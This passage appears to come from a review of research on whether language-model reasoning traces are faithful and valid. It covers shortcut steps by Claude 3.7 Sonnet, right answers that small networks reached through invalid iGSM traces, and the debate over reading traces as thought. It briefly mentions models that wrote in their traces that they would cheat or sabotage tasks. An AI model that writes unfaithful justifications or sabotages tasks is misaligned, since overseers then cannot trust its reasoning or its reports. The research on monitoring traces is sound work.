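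An invalid step may be a mistake rather than an unfaithful step, so Arcuschin and colleagues asked each model, in a separate conversation, to judge the steps in its own responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking called 17 of its 21 confirmed shortcut steps clearly invalid, compared with 88 of the other 1,240 steps, or 7%. It could evidently recognize most of these shortcuts when asked to judge them, but this doesn't prove that it recognized them while writing. The evidence for the weaker models is thin, as Qwen 72B recognized only 3 of its 14 shortcut steps.

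Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced shortcuts even on problems from the December 2024 competition, which took place after its training data ended. This suggests that it was not always remembering answers and inventing arguments for them. Of 91 correct responses, 14 contained a confirmed shortcut. Shortcuts also seem more likely on some problems. When the researchers ran the model twice more on the 13 problems with confirmed shortcuts, 17 of the 26 new responses contained one. Only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer, compared with 8 of the 9 without a shortcut.

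### Right answers with invalid traces

People and language models can disagree about whether a step in ordinary prose is valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using artificial school maths problems in which a program can check every step. The problems come from iGSM, a generator that records which quantities each result depends on.

In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts:

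1. Manatees per marsh: 18 + 3 = 21
2. Salivary glands per manatee: 21
3. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16
4. Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14

The checking program verifies that the trace defines every quantity before using it, that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the trace ends with the quantity in the question. The researchers trained a small network with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. All its training traces were valid. They then tested it on longer problems, with 4,096 problems at each length:

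| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Share of right answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Invalid traces whose fault shows only when compared with the problem | 19 of 20 | 200 of 256 | 384 of 750 |

As the problems got longer than those in training, a right answer became weaker evidence of a valid trace. About half of the faulty traces on the longest problems were readable and had correct arithmetic, so a reader would have to compare each step with the problem to find the fault. Most of the others did not follow the required format at all.

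Luck explains only some of the right answers that follow invalid traces. On the longest problems, 39.7% of all responses had both a right answer and a valid trace. If nearly all valid traces led to right answers, about 60% of the traces were invalid, and about 30% of those still ended with the right answer, compared with the roughly 15% that always answering 0 would get right.

The program is also stricter than a mathematician in one respect. A model fails the check if it adds the 21 manatees instead of the 21 salivary glands in step 3, even though the problem states that the two numbers are equal and the result is the same. The 31.6% may therefore include some traces that a person would accept.

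Puduppully and colleagues then trained other networks on damaged traces. They either took the traces from unrelated problems or scrambled the words in the first part of each trace and left the rest intact. A further network learned to answer without any trace. The table shows the share of right answers:

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
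| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From unrelated problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The networks trained on damaged traces never wrote a valid trace. With traces from unrelated problems, the network did no better than with no trace, so the text did not help it. The 82% accuracy came mostly from short problems that it could solve without written steps. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the network did far better than without a trace on problems with 15 or 20 operations, so its answers must have depended on text that fails the check. The scrambled part still contained the right names and values, and the rest of the trace was readable. A trace can therefore be useful without being a valid derivation,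 but this result does not show that its content is irrelevant.

In earlier work on iGSM, other researchers took the absence of unnecessary steps in a trace as a sign that networks plan which quantities to compute. Puduppully and colleagues found that this conciseness depends heavily on the training examples, so part of what looks like planning is a learned habit. When they trained a network on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its own traces for 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after the usual training. When they asked the normally trained network about a different quantity in the same problem, it sometimes kept working toward the quantity in the original question.

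All these networks were tiny compared with current models, and the researchers warn against applying the percentages to leading systems. They also state that they did not measure faithfulness. If a network used the wrong quantity in step 3, its trace may still be an accurate record of that mistake.

### The dispute over how to read traces

Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, leads a group at Arizona State University that opposes reading traces as thought. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued against it in a 2026 position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* The group relies mainly on tasks where a program can check the trace. Besides the school problems, these include mazes and question answering, where models also gave right answers after invalid traces. The training method also supports their case,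 since a reward for the final answer doesn't require a valid derivation. However, their experiments mostly test whether traces are valid, and an invalid trace can still be an accurate record of how a model went wrong.

*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that researchers should ask what the tokens do rather than what they appear to mean. A network stores no separate record between one token and the next, so the tokens have to carry the state of the computation forward. The paper distinguishes these reasoning tokens from the "reasoning text", which is the same tokens read as English. It relies on earlier findings that the text is not a faithful explanation, and on how language models generate text. This view fits the scrambled traces well, which helped the network although a person could not follow them. But it doesn't predict how often the English meaning will mislead a reader.

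Korbak and colleagues agree that traces are incomplete, but consider them informative when a task is too hard to do without text. They rely on the argument about layers and on cases in which models wrote in their traces that they were going to cheat or sabotage a task. They admit it is unclear how many of those models needed to write this and how many merely tended to. Their argument will also apply to fewer mathematics problems as models learn to solve more of them without written working.

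Korbak and colleagues and *State over Tokens* both treat the trace as a memory that the model uses, but they differ over whether the ordinary meaning of the text is a good guide to what that memory contains. Some evidence suggests that it is for numbers in a calculation. In Lanham and colleagues' problem about televisions, the model's calculation followed the altered percentage, as a person's would. Researchers can run this test on any written number because they can predict how the result should change. They have no such prediction for a phrase like "after careful examination", so it is much harder to test whether anything in the computation corresponds to it.
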